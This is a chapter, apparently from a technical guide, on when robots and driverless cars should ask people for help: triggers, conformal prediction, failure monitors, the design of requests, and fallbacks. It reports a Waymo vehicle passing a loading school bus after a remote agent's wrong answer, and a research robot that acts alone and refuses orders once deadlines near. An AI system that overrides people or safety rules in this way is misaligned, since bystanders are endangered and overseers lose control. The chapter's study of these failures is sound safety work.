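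Either way, the entry permission is still only a rule, and someone may forget to ask for it, but a gate can enforce it. The European Union's regulation requires an interlocked guard to stop the machine when the guard opens and to prevent it from starting until the guard has closed. If someone could reach the danger before the machine stops, the guard must also stay locked until the risk has passed. This suits a fenced robot cell better than a mine several kilometres across, where people would soon leave a boundary gate permanently open if opening it stopped every truck.

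A closed gate also doesn't prove that the area is empty. If two technicians go in and one comes out, the gate looks the same as if both had left. A common solution is to give each person a key from a rack by the gate and design the control system so the machine can't start until every key is back.

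## Detecting situations that need a person

Guards and protective stops deal with dangers that engineers identified in advance, but many problems in the warehouse look harmless at first. For example, a packer asks for "the blue tote" when there are two on the shelf, or the gripper slips off a wet handle for the third time. No rule on the manager's sheet forbids the next attempt, and the laser scanner won't stop it. The robot needs a *trigger*, a measured condition that makes it stop and ask for a person. The message it sends is a *request*.

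### What sets off a request

| Trigger | What the machine can measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A permission is about to be exceeded | The margin left before the limit, or a plan that the checker has rejected | Every route to bench 2 crosses a closed aisle |
| The instruction is ambiguous | How many readings of the order remain plausible | "The blue tote", when there are two |
| The scene is unfamiliar | How far the camera image differs from images of earlier successful runs | Someone has wrapped a rack in plastic sheeting |
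| The task is failing | Time without progress, repeated attempts, erratic planned movements | The gripper slips off a handle again |
| A person is at risk | Distance, closing speed, and whether the machine can still stop safely | A picker walks backwards towards the robot |
| The supervisor is overloaded or absent | Unanswered requests, time to reply, the handset's connection | Three requests have waited for two minutes |

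The margin before a limit is the easiest of these to measure, because the checker already calculates it. The robot can ask about the closed aisle before it sets off. When a person is at risk, the robot must stop before sending its message, because nobody can answer a handset within half a second. If the supervisor is absent, sending another request to the same handset is useless, so the robot should put off any job that may need approval and the software should alert someone else.

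Unfamiliar scenes are easy to confuse with failing tasks. Plastic sheeting changes the camera image a great deal but may not affect the robot's lift, and a tote with a cracked handle looks normal until it falls. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents a monitor that first flags anything unlike the recorded demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard the changes that don't threaten the task.

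Some triggers are events, such as losing a sensor or finding no path to the goal. Others compare a measurement with a threshold that someone has to choose. Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, use both kinds and set their thresholds by experiment. Designers can also estimate a threshold by weighing the harm from mistakes against the burden of asking questions.

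### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose there is a chance *p* that the robot's next action is a costly error, with a loss *L*. If the robot acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays *c* for the packer's time and its own waiting. The packer may also miss the error, with a chance *q*, and then the loss happens anyway. Asking therefore costs c + pqL on average, and the robot should ask when

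c + pqL < pL, which means p > c / (L(1 − q))

If an error ruins €5,000 of goods, a question costs €2, and the packer misses one error in ten, the threshold for asking is an error probability of 2 / (5,000 × 0.9) = 0.00044, or about 1 in 2,250. The robot should therefore ask even at 99.9% confidence.

The next table shows what happens as the packer becomes less careful. The last column uses a p of 1%, so acting alone costs €50 on average.

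| Chance q that the packer misses the error | Ask when p exceeds | Average cost of asking when p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,250 | €7 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,250 | €27 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 250 | €47 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 25 | €51.50 |

Under this rule, the robot asks an inattentive supervisor less often, because each question achieves less. At q = 0.9 the robot should still ask under this rule, but asking saves only €3 out of €50. If a packer could carry the tote by hand for €10, the manager should forbid the robot to carry it.

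The threshold also depends heavily on L. If the worst outcome is a misplaced tote that costs €20 to find, the robot should ask only when p exceeds about one in nine. A single confidence threshold for all of a robot's jobs will therefore be badly wrong for some of them. The rule is meant only for damage and delay. The safety functions should handle any risk of injury, such as to a packer's hand.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

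The rule needs a value for p, and a language model's own confidence is a poor substitute because models are often sure of wrong answers. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that compares the model's confidence with cases whose answers are known. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, handles orders such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. It works like this:

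1. The designer collects a *calibration set* of situations typical of the robot's work, and a person labels the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each situation, the language model lists four possible actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.
3. The situation's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
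4. The designer chooses a tolerable error rate ε and sorts the N scores from low to high. The cut-off *s* is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 situations and an error rate of 15%, it is the 341st score.
5. In a new situation, the software keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − s.
6. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

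Suppose the 341st score is 0.88, so actions with a probability of at least 0.12 stay in the set. A packer tells the robot to bring the tape. The model gives 0.55 to the tote of packing tape, 0.30 to the masking tape and 0.08 to the tape measures. The first two stay in the set, so the robot asks which tape the packer means. If the model had given 0.93 to the packing tape, the robot would have fetched it without asking.

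The method works because a new situation's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. The right action is left out of the set only if that score ranks above the 341st, and the chance of that is at most 60 in 401, or just under 15%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger sets and more requests for help. In a kitchen test, KnowNo requested help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the share of correct plans stayed about the same.

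### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that, for 99% of possible calibration sets, the robot completes at least 1 − ε of new tasks correctly if those tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration set. With 400 examples and an 85% setting, an unlucky calibration set could give a success rate of only about 81%, so a designer who wants to guarantee 85% has to calibrate at about 89%.

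The proof also assumes that the model's description of the scene lists the objects correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that the arm can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where KnowNo chose correctly in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it completed the task in 51%.

The guarantee holds only on average over all tasks. A robot that is always right about boxes and wrong about half of all bottles would still meet an 85% target if three tasks in ten involved bottles. Every error also counts equally, whether the robot puts an apple in the wrong bin or a metal bowl in the microwave.

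When errors are serious, their rate must be far lower than 15%. To limit errors to 1 in 2,250, the designer needs at least 2,249 labelled examples. With fewer, the position in step 4 is higher than the number of scores, so every action stays in the set and the robot always asks. With exactly 2,249, the worst example determines the cut-off, and the robot would probably still ask almost every time. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to handle frequent, minor confusion, such as which tape to fetch, but a prohibition or a physical check is likely to work better for rare, serious errors.

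Even at moderate targets, the robots ask for help often. In a test where an arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, KnowNo asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so robots in a warehouse should ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce requests by including conformal prediction in the model's training and rewarding the model for producing smaller sets of possible actions. It reports significantly fewer requests than earlier methods at the same coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right action).

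KnowNo also can't detect when its arm is unable to do any of the listed actions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds this ability. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and chooses among them, plus a "none of the above" option. If one movement remains after the conformal step, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer it and learns from the correction.

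This saved effort because answering a question is easier than steering an arm. In a task with a cup and two bins, people intervened during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the robot's control program triggered the intervention. When the robot had to insert a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively. The advantage over a watching person was small in this second task, but that person had to watch every run.

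### Why the guarantee lapses when conditions change

The argument about 401 equally likely positions fails when new situations differ systematically from the calibration set. A new product range, packers who phrase their orders differently, or changes that nobody in the warehouse would notice can all cause this.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on a multiple-choice benchmark with a target of 90%. They kept the models and questions the same and changed only two settings: the numerical precision at which the computer stores the model, which engineers often reduce to save memory, and the "temperature", which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the prediction set contained the right answer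 90.2% of the time. When they didn't match, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. These were exam questions, so the figures don't transfer directly to a robot. But a supplier could easily compress a model to fit a cheaper computer without telling the customer, and the robot's guarantee would then no longer apply. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might be used and keeping the most cautious cut-off. This makes the sets larger, which means more requests in the warehouse.

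Learning has the same effect. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training because the robot's movements have changed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that when a control program adjusts its own safety margins, the system behaves differently, which can invalidate the guarantee that justified the adjustment.

Tasks with several steps are also difficult because each action changes what the robot meets next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the method's central assumption less plausible for such tasks. Ren and colleagues address this by calibrating on whole tasks and scoring each task by its least confident step. This makes the method valid for tasks like those in the calibration set, but a new kind of task still needs new calibration examples.

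A team can check whether the guarantee still holds. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease on patients from a different source. Coverage fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. The study recommends measuring coverage in use because such a drop is an obvious warning. In the warehouse, someone could label the right action for fifty recent decisions each month. With an 85% target, the robot's sets should include the right action in about 42 of the fifty cases. If they include it in only 35, the robot needs recalibrating.

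### Detecting that a task is failing

KnowNo needs a list of actions to choose from, but vision-language-action models and similar controllers that learn from demonstrations don't produce one by themselves. Three detectors from 2025 look for signs that a robot with such a controller is about to fail.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model while it controls a robot. When these models fail, their internal signals tend to fall into the same region, even in different tasks. SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise that region. This matters for general-purpose robots, which often get tasks that nobody has collected failures for.

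Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. It learns what the robot normally sees and does, and raises an alarm when the current run looks too unusual for that stage of the task.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also train on successes alone. Their detector, FIPER, predicts a failure only when the camera images have been unfamiliar for a while and the robot's possible next movements are scattered, meaning that they form no clear groups. Two tight groups are normal when, for example, the robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

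| Detector | Tasks | How well it separated failures from successes | When it warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Simulated household tasks, and 13 tasks on a real arm | On new simulated tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time | Often early in the run |
| FAIL-Detect | Four simulated tasks; folding a towel and wiping up a spill on a real robot | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot | Before an average successful run would have ended |
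| FIPER | Three simulated tasks; folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots | Caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes | On average, 30% of the way to the time limit |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so a coin toss scores 50%. All three detectors in the table did much better than chance but still made many mistakes. The table can't be used to rank them, because each team used its own tasks and measures.

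Warning times are hard to interpret without knowing when the damage would occur. In a job with a 60-second time limit, FIPER's average warning comes after 18 seconds, which is useful if the tote would fall at 40 seconds but not if it would fall at 15. A designer should compare the time between the warning and the damage with the time a person takes to respond. In SAFE, people marked when each run began to fail, which makes such a comparison possible, and the detector could sometimes warn before that moment.

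Designers can trade missed failures against false alarms. With a more cautious threshold, FIPER wrongly flagged 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures. Its warnings came, on average, at 47% of the time limit. One version that raised the alarm on either sign caught every failure but also wrongly flagged 95% of successes.

All three teams use conformal prediction to set the threshold, but here it guarantees only a limit on false alarms during successful runs under the calibration conditions. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the guarantee. FIPER's best results came from a type of threshold that its proof doesn't cover.

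Changed conditions also make these detectors less reliable. When Xu and colleagues gave the real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most of the methods they tried flagged most runs as failures, including many that succeeded. Recalculating the thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions helped. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

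Later work looks for signals that take less computation. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only two, the disagreement between successive batches of planned movement and the size of the movements. This suits a robot with a small computer better than some earlier methods, which generate many alternative movements at every step. Xu and colleagues tested one such method that needed 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own.

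### Requests based on self-confidence

The simplest alternative is for the robot to ask its supervisor for help when a measure of its self-confidence falls below a threshold. In JISA, which works this way, the robot does all the sensing, planning and acting, and the supervisor can also step in without being asked.

Sidaoui and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot that was mapping a building. Such a robot keeps many guesses about its own position, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its confidence is

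N = 1 / (the sum of the squared weights)

With 50 equally good guesses, N is 50. If one guess has 90% of the weight and the others share the rest, N falls to about 1.2, so almost none of the guesses still fit the sensor data. When N fell below the threshold, the robot stopped and asked a person to confirm or correct its position. Every map made this way was usable, compared with 57% of the 54 maps the robot made alone, though there were far fewer runs with help.

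The person had to change the position in only 9.5% of the requests. The rest interrupted someone just to confirm that the robot was right. These interruptions may still have been worthwhile, since one wrong position can spoil a whole map, but they would be tiresome for a packer who is busy filling boxes.

Self-confidence worked here because N measures something that goes wrong in a well-understood way. It works much less well when "confidence" means the probability a large model gives to its own output. In the tests with *SAFE*, such measures ranked failed runs above successful ones 54% to 62% of the time on new simulated tasks, where chance would give 50%. The model's internal signals contained much more information about failure than these probabilities did.

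*CalVLA* (2026) trains a robot model on the outcomes of its own attempts so that it gives better confidence estimates. The model became better at telling its failures from its successes than several versions without this training, but it wasn't clearly better than a simple readout of its internal signals, and its average task success rate fell. A separate detector seems the safer choice for now.

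### When most requests are needless

A detector with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly needless requests, because situations that need a person are rare. Suppose the robots make 1,000 decisions in a night and ten need a person. A detector that catches 90% of those ten and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest will produce nine necessary requests and about 50 needless ones.

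| | Needs a person | Doesn't need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 9 | about 50 |
| Robot doesn't ask | 1 | about 940 |

Only nine of the packer's 59 requests (about 15%) matter. Detecting 99% of the real cases barely changes that share, because about 50 requests are still needless. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% reduces the needless requests to about ten, so a buyer should ask about the false-alarm rate first. FIPER's 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate would produce nine correct requests and nearly 350 needless ones, although the researchers created failures on purpose in their tests and didn't tune it for a warehouse.

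None of this seems to matter under the rule for asking. If each error loses €5,000 and q = 0.1, the 59 requests cost €118 and prevent about €40,500 of damage. Asking about all 1,000 decisions would save more overall, because it costs €2,000 and prevents €45,000 of damage.

That calculation assumes the packer is as careful with the thousandth request as with the first. If asking about everything raises q from 10% to just over 15%, the detector becomes the better choice. q would probably rise by more than that, because the packer would be approving 99 harmless actions for every harmful one. The main benefit of a good detector is that it keeps requests rare enough for people to go on reading them. Since q depends on how many requests the supervisor gets, a designer has to measure it with the actual number, including requests from the other robots.

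### When the machine is confident and wrong

The worst errors are those for which the robot never asks for help. If it misreads the label on a tote and is 99.99% sure of its reading, the estimated p is below 1 in 2,250, so under the rule for asking it goes ahead. Conformal prediction also allows such errors, because the permitted 15% includes cases in which only one action remains in the set and it is the wrong one.

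On unfamiliar patients in the kidney study, one model gave a single answer every time and another did so for 99% of patients. This looks like certainty, but about three quarters of those single answers were wrong. *ELLIPSE* (2026) found a similar pattern in a robot on stairs. When a person drove the robot in zigzags unlike its training, a version calibrated on clean demonstrations gave the smallest margins of error, and its errors exceeded those margins most often.

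Some overconfidence comes from how a designer asks the model to choose. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten movements the model generates lead to the right-hand hole, it confidently picks one, although the user may be left-handed. They instead have the model first list what the user might mean and then judge the movements against each possibility, which gives "none of the above" a substantial probability. This gave a better balance between coverage and needless questions than having the model reason step by step. The method can't help with a possibility that the model doesn't list.

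An independent monitor can catch errors that don't lower the robot's confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, presents a monitor called Sentinel that runs two checks. The first detects erratic behaviour by checking whether successive batches of planned movement agree with each other. The second uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. A robot that consistently stacks totes on the wrong bench passes the first check but may fail the second. Römer and colleagues object that such video checks are slow and raise the alarm only after something has gone wrong. They would therefore be too late to stop a tote from falling, but could still help when a tote has been put on the wrong bench.

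A second monitor adds false alarms. Suppose it catches 70% of the cases that the first detector misses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless decisions. In the example of 1,000 decisions, it would catch the one missed case on seven nights out of ten and add about 47 needless requests every night. Simple physical checks often do better. A barcode reader on the gripper can compare the tote's number with the order, and a scale can show that a supposedly empty tote weighs six kilograms. These checks rarely raise false alarms, and they don't depend on the model's identification of what the gripper is holding.

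People also notice things that no trigger covers. The mapping robot's laser scanned at one height, so it missed a table top above that, and it had trouble with glass walls. The robot's confidence didn't fall, because it had no evidence that anything was there. The supervisor, wearing a headset that overlaid the map on the real room, saw that the table was missing from the map and drew it in.

Sidaoui and colleagues tested the value of such checks more directly with software that reassembled cut-up pictures. The software asked a human supervisor for help with plain pieces, such as patches of sky, because those are easy to mismatch. But it also misplaced some richly patterned pieces and never asked for help with those. In four comparisons, the pictures came out better when the supervisor could remove any misplaced piece than when they could only answer requests. With both kinds of help, the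 software put 96.5% of pieces in exactly the right place, compared with 88.5% for the automatic method it was based on.

Watching a puzzle on a screen is much easier than watching four robots while packing boxes. Random spot checks wouldn't find many errors either. In the example, about one in 940 decisions that triggered no request was wrong, so a packer who checked twenty a night would find an error about once every seven weeks. It makes more sense to check known blind spots. The manager could have someone compare the robots' map with the real aisles whenever a rack moves, and inspect the first ten totes of any new type.

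## Asking for help, handing over and acting on the answer

When a trigger fires, the robot has to explain its problem to someone who was thinking about something else. The packer who picks up the handset hasn't seen the aisle, may not remember which robot went there, and has a half-filled carton on the bench. If the message only reads "Robot 3 needs help", the packer has to find out everything else. Some packers will walk over and look, and others will press whichever button dismisses the message.

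### What a request should contain

For a trolley push, which needs approval under rule 6, a usable request would show a camera image of the trolley, with the proposed path drawn on it, above a text like this:

> Robot 3 is in aisle 4, where an empty trolley blocks the way to bench 2. Should the robot push the trolley 1.5 m towards the end wall? The floor behind the trolley is out of view. If no one answers by 22:14, the robot will back out and take the long way round.

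The machine's request for help covers what it has detected, what it proposes to do, what is uncertain, how long it can wait and what it will do if nobody answers. Naming the uncertainty is probably the most useful part, because it gives the packer something specific to check. A figure such as "87% confident" is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about the trolley, the floor or the route.

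The deadline lets the packer finish taping a carton before answering. If the packer is happy for the robot to take the long way round, they don't need to answer. The last part also tests the design, because a designer who can't fill it in hasn't decided what the robot does when nobody replies.

The picture may be two minutes old by the time the packer presses the button. If someone has walked up to the trolley in the meantime, the robot has to ask again, as after a restart.

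### Four ways to ask

In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers the machine's questions or suggests an action but doesn't steer. In a full takeover, the person controls the machine directly. A takeover is one kind of *transfer of control*, which means passing a decision or direct control between a person and a machine.

| Form of request | What the person supplies | Where it fits | How it tends to fail |
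|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One word | A single proposal that the person can check in an image | The person answers from habit or misreads the question |
| Choice among options | A selection | An order with several plausible meanings | The right option isn't on the list |
| Suggested path | A route, which the machine checks and drives | A machine that can drive but can't tell which way is acceptable | The scene changes, or the image hides an obstacle |
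| Full takeover | Continuous steering | A movement the machine can't make by itself | The picture arrives late, or the person misjudges the surroundings |

Forms further down the table take more effort from the person and suffer more from a slow connection, so it makes sense to use the first one that can settle the problem. Sometimes that form is more involved than a yes-or-no question. Guiding a robot around a pallet with six separate approvals takes longer than drawing one line on a map, and the packer will probably have stopped reading the requests by the fourth.

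A list of options needs a "none of these" button. Without one, a packer who wants the tape measures has to choose between two rolls of tape. KnowNo adds a similar option to its own list for the same reason.

Few driverless car companies let remote staff take full control of a car. Tesla told a US Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has since filed a crash report formally classified as a remote operator collision.

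### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils on a street with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus.

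*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo vehicle that sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. The investigators have not assigned a probable cause.

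Until the answer arrived, the vehicle was doing the right thing. Asking for help made the outcome worse.

The question itself was risky. It asked two things at once, whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that either was false. It also didn't propose an action, so the agent couldn't tell from the wording alone that "No" would send the car past the bus. "Stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. Keep waiting until the arm folds?" would have been harder to get wrong, and a person who says yes to everything would have kept the car stopped. The passing traffic may also have made the wrong answer look plausible.

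Waymo had recently repaired a different fault with the same result. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo with the US road safety regulator, explains that the software had a feature to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which included school buses. While yielding to a bus, the software could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. As with the warehouse's rules 5 and 7, one rule required the machine to stay out of a place and another required it to move, and the machine followed the wrong one. The feature was old, but the conflict appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the vehicle predicted what other road users would do.

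Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. The update removed one cause of the violation, but in January a person's answer introduced another. A designer who fixes a rule in the planner should also check whether a human's reply can override it.

The matter is still open. On 9 November 2026 the regulator began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is a hopeful sign, though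 a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

### When an answer contradicts the sensors

Waymo says its remote staff give advice and the vehicle decides. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the staff don't watch vehicles continuously but respond to specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their suggestions. All seven companies that Senator Markey wrote to in February 2026 gave a similar assurance. Zoox stated that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office replies that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances.

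The companies may well be right about collisions. A vehicle whose sensors detect a child in front of it can brake whatever the agent has suggested, and according to Waymo's recall filing, the sensors for avoiding people kept working while vehicles passed the buses. But the law on school buses is meant to protect the child who hasn't yet stepped out from behind the bus, when no sensor data contradicts the agent's advice. A deeper problem is that a machine that asks for help because it can't decide a question is badly placed to judge the answer.

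It can still avoid throwing away its own evidence. Imagine a vehicle that puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and an agent who gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

That is much lower than 90%, but nobody would want a car to pass a bus with a one-in-six chance that children are boarding. If the vehicle had started at 50%, the same answer would have lowered the figure to 2%. An answer from a reliable person can therefore settle a real doubt but shouldn't override strong evidence. A second agent's "No" would reduce the 16% to about 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they won't be if both look at the same blurred picture.

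The machine's response should depend on whether the answer makes it more or less cautious. It can immediately obey an answer that makes it more cautious, even if the person is wrong, because the mistake usually just causes a delay. An answer that would lift a protective rule needs more support. While the sensors still show the reason for the rule, the machine should stay where it is, tell the person what it has detected and where, and ask someone else to confirm. It should stop waiting for a reply if the situation resolves itself, for example when a school bus folds its stop arm.

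This will sometimes leave a vehicle stuck behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm, angering the drivers behind it. A second person with a better view or authority over such cases has to be able to release the vehicle. Waymo already has a separate team in the United States for more complex tasks, such as dealing with emergency services, so adding a second step for a few kinds of answer seems feasible.

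By the same principle, a robot in the warehouse isn't allowed to push a trolley when its gripper's force sensor registers 30 kg of goods, even if a packer has answered that the trolley is empty.

### Delay in the connection and delay in the person

*Latency* is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. The Senate inquiry asked each company for its average and worst-case latency, but the answers were patchy.

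| Company | One-way latency reported |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for staff in the US, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to person, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

Waymo describes its two figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer. The inquiry's report cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A car driven remotely at 10 miles per hour covers about 4.5 m every second. With a delay of 300 ms in each direction, it travels 2.7 m between the camera recording an obstacle and the brake command arriving, not counting the driver's reaction time. The same delay has almost no effect on a stationary car waiting for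 a yes or a no. Tesla lets its staff steer, so it is worrying that the company supplied no latency figure.

A slow connection, which Senator Markey's office asks about, probably didn't cause the mistake in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, the car was standing still, and the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it drove past, so the agent's answer of "No" was wrong whichever image the agent was looking at.

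People add far more delay than the network does. In a driving simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that even after taking over, drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

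These people were sitting in the vehicle with the road in front of them. A remote operator, or a packer with their back to the aisle, knows less about the situation at the moment of handover. The slowest people also matter more to a designer than the average, because a system that allows ten seconds will fail anyone who needs 25. It is safer to stop the machine before it hands over, so that the person can take as long as they need. If the machine can't stop, as with an aircraft or a truck on a steep ramp, the warning has to come early enough for the slowest person on the shift.

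### When nobody answers

A *fallback* is what the machine does when it may not go on and no person has answered. There are four basic choices:

- Wait where it is. This works for a robot at a shelf that doesn't know which blue tote the packer meant, but not for one standing in a fire door.
- Stop the job and move to a safe place and state. Several driverless car companies told the Senate inquiry that their vehicles do this when the connection fails, typically by pulling over to the side of the road.
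- Reduce the task. The robot leaves the trolley, delivers the totes it can reach by another aisle, and reports the one it couldn't.
- Act without an answer.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey fairly objects that using pulling over as a fallback assumes the vehicle can do so without guidance. A vehicle that has asked for help because it can't find a way through roadworks may also be unable to find the kerb. If help doesn't arrive, the vehicle should have a fallback it can carry out without that help.

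If nobody answers a machine's request for help, the machine may act only if someone has already given it permission to act without an answer. The manager could write that a robot must ask which blue tote to bring, but may choose by itself if nobody has answered within ten minutes. Exchanging a wrong tote takes a few minutes, but the same rule would be reckless for pushing trolleys, because the robot can't tell from the lack of an answer whether somebody is standing behind the trolley.

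### Planning for silence before asking

A machine can do better than ask first and think about silence later. In a 2002 article, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe criticise systems that make a single choice between deciding alone and handing the decision to a person. If the person doesn't reply, everyone who depends on the decision has to wait. Their alternative is a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence planned in advance from three kinds of step:

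- **A**: the machine tries to make the decision itself.
- **H**: it gives the decision to a human and waits.
- **D**: it changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to buy time, for example by announcing a delay.

In the ADH strategy, the machine first tries to decide. If it can't decide in time, it tells the others that the job will be late and then asks a person. The steps stop as soon as whoever has control decides.

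The best strategy is the one with the highest expected value for the whole team, after subtracting the costs of waiting and rearranging. An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. The packer's answer gives the correct choice of tote, which is worth €10, while the robot's own guess is worth €6 on average. Each minute of waiting costs €1 because the bench stands idle. The packer has a 70% chance of being nearby and answering after one minute, and a 30% chance of being on a break and answering after 20. For €2, the robot can have another job sent to the bench, after which waiting costs nothing.

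| Strategy | Packer nearby (70%) | Packer on a break (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: decide alone at once | €6 | €6 | €6.00 |
| H: ask and wait | €9 | −€10 | €3.30 |
| HA: ask, then decide alone after a minute | €9 | €5 | €7.80 |
| HDH: ask, rearrange after a minute, keep waiting | €9 | €7 | €8.40 |

Asking and waiting with no time limit is the worst strategy here, even though the packer gives better answers than the robot. Adding a time limit more than doubles that strategy's value. Rearranging the work is better still as long as it costs less than €4. If it costs more, the robot should make its own choice after waiting a minute.

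Scerri and colleagues have a program work out the strategy using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for choosing actions by their uncertain later consequences. Experiments with the model unexpectedly showed that a machine may act alone more often when the penalty for rearranging is very low or very high, and turn to people more often when it is moderate.

They also used the method in software assistants that, for more than six months, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunches and found speakers for their users at a research institute of the University of Southern California. An early version that made one-off transfers of control had failed badly. The version with strategies made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone, often passing control several times when a user didn't respond. The team judged its choices to be consistently sensible.

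A late meeting is a mild failure, though, and valuing outcomes in euros makes it dangerously easy to trade an injury against an idle bench. The users asked for something firmer than expected value, so the developers added constraints that let users forbid an action or require the system to hand them control in certain cases. In the warehouse, the permission sheet sets these constraints, and the calculation chooses only among the actions the sheet allows.

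### Robots that go ahead

In 2009, Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* tested how people react when a robot stops waiting for them, using ten students who had no experience of robots. Each student played the leader of a team exploring a planet. The student solved multiplication problems that stood for rock measurements while directing a simulated robot by voice to find a spot with good radio reception. The run failed if the robot didn't send the results within four minutes.

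Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could act by itself. The second robot gave each goal a priority, which was its importance multiplied by its urgency. Obeying commands had a constant priority, while finding a transmission spot and sending the data became more urgent as time ran out. The robot would start looking for a spot after 150 seconds and start the transmission after 195 seconds, even if nobody had told it to. It announced these changes and gave a reason whenever it refused an order.

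| Average per student | Robot waits for orders | Robot may act alone |
|---|---|---|
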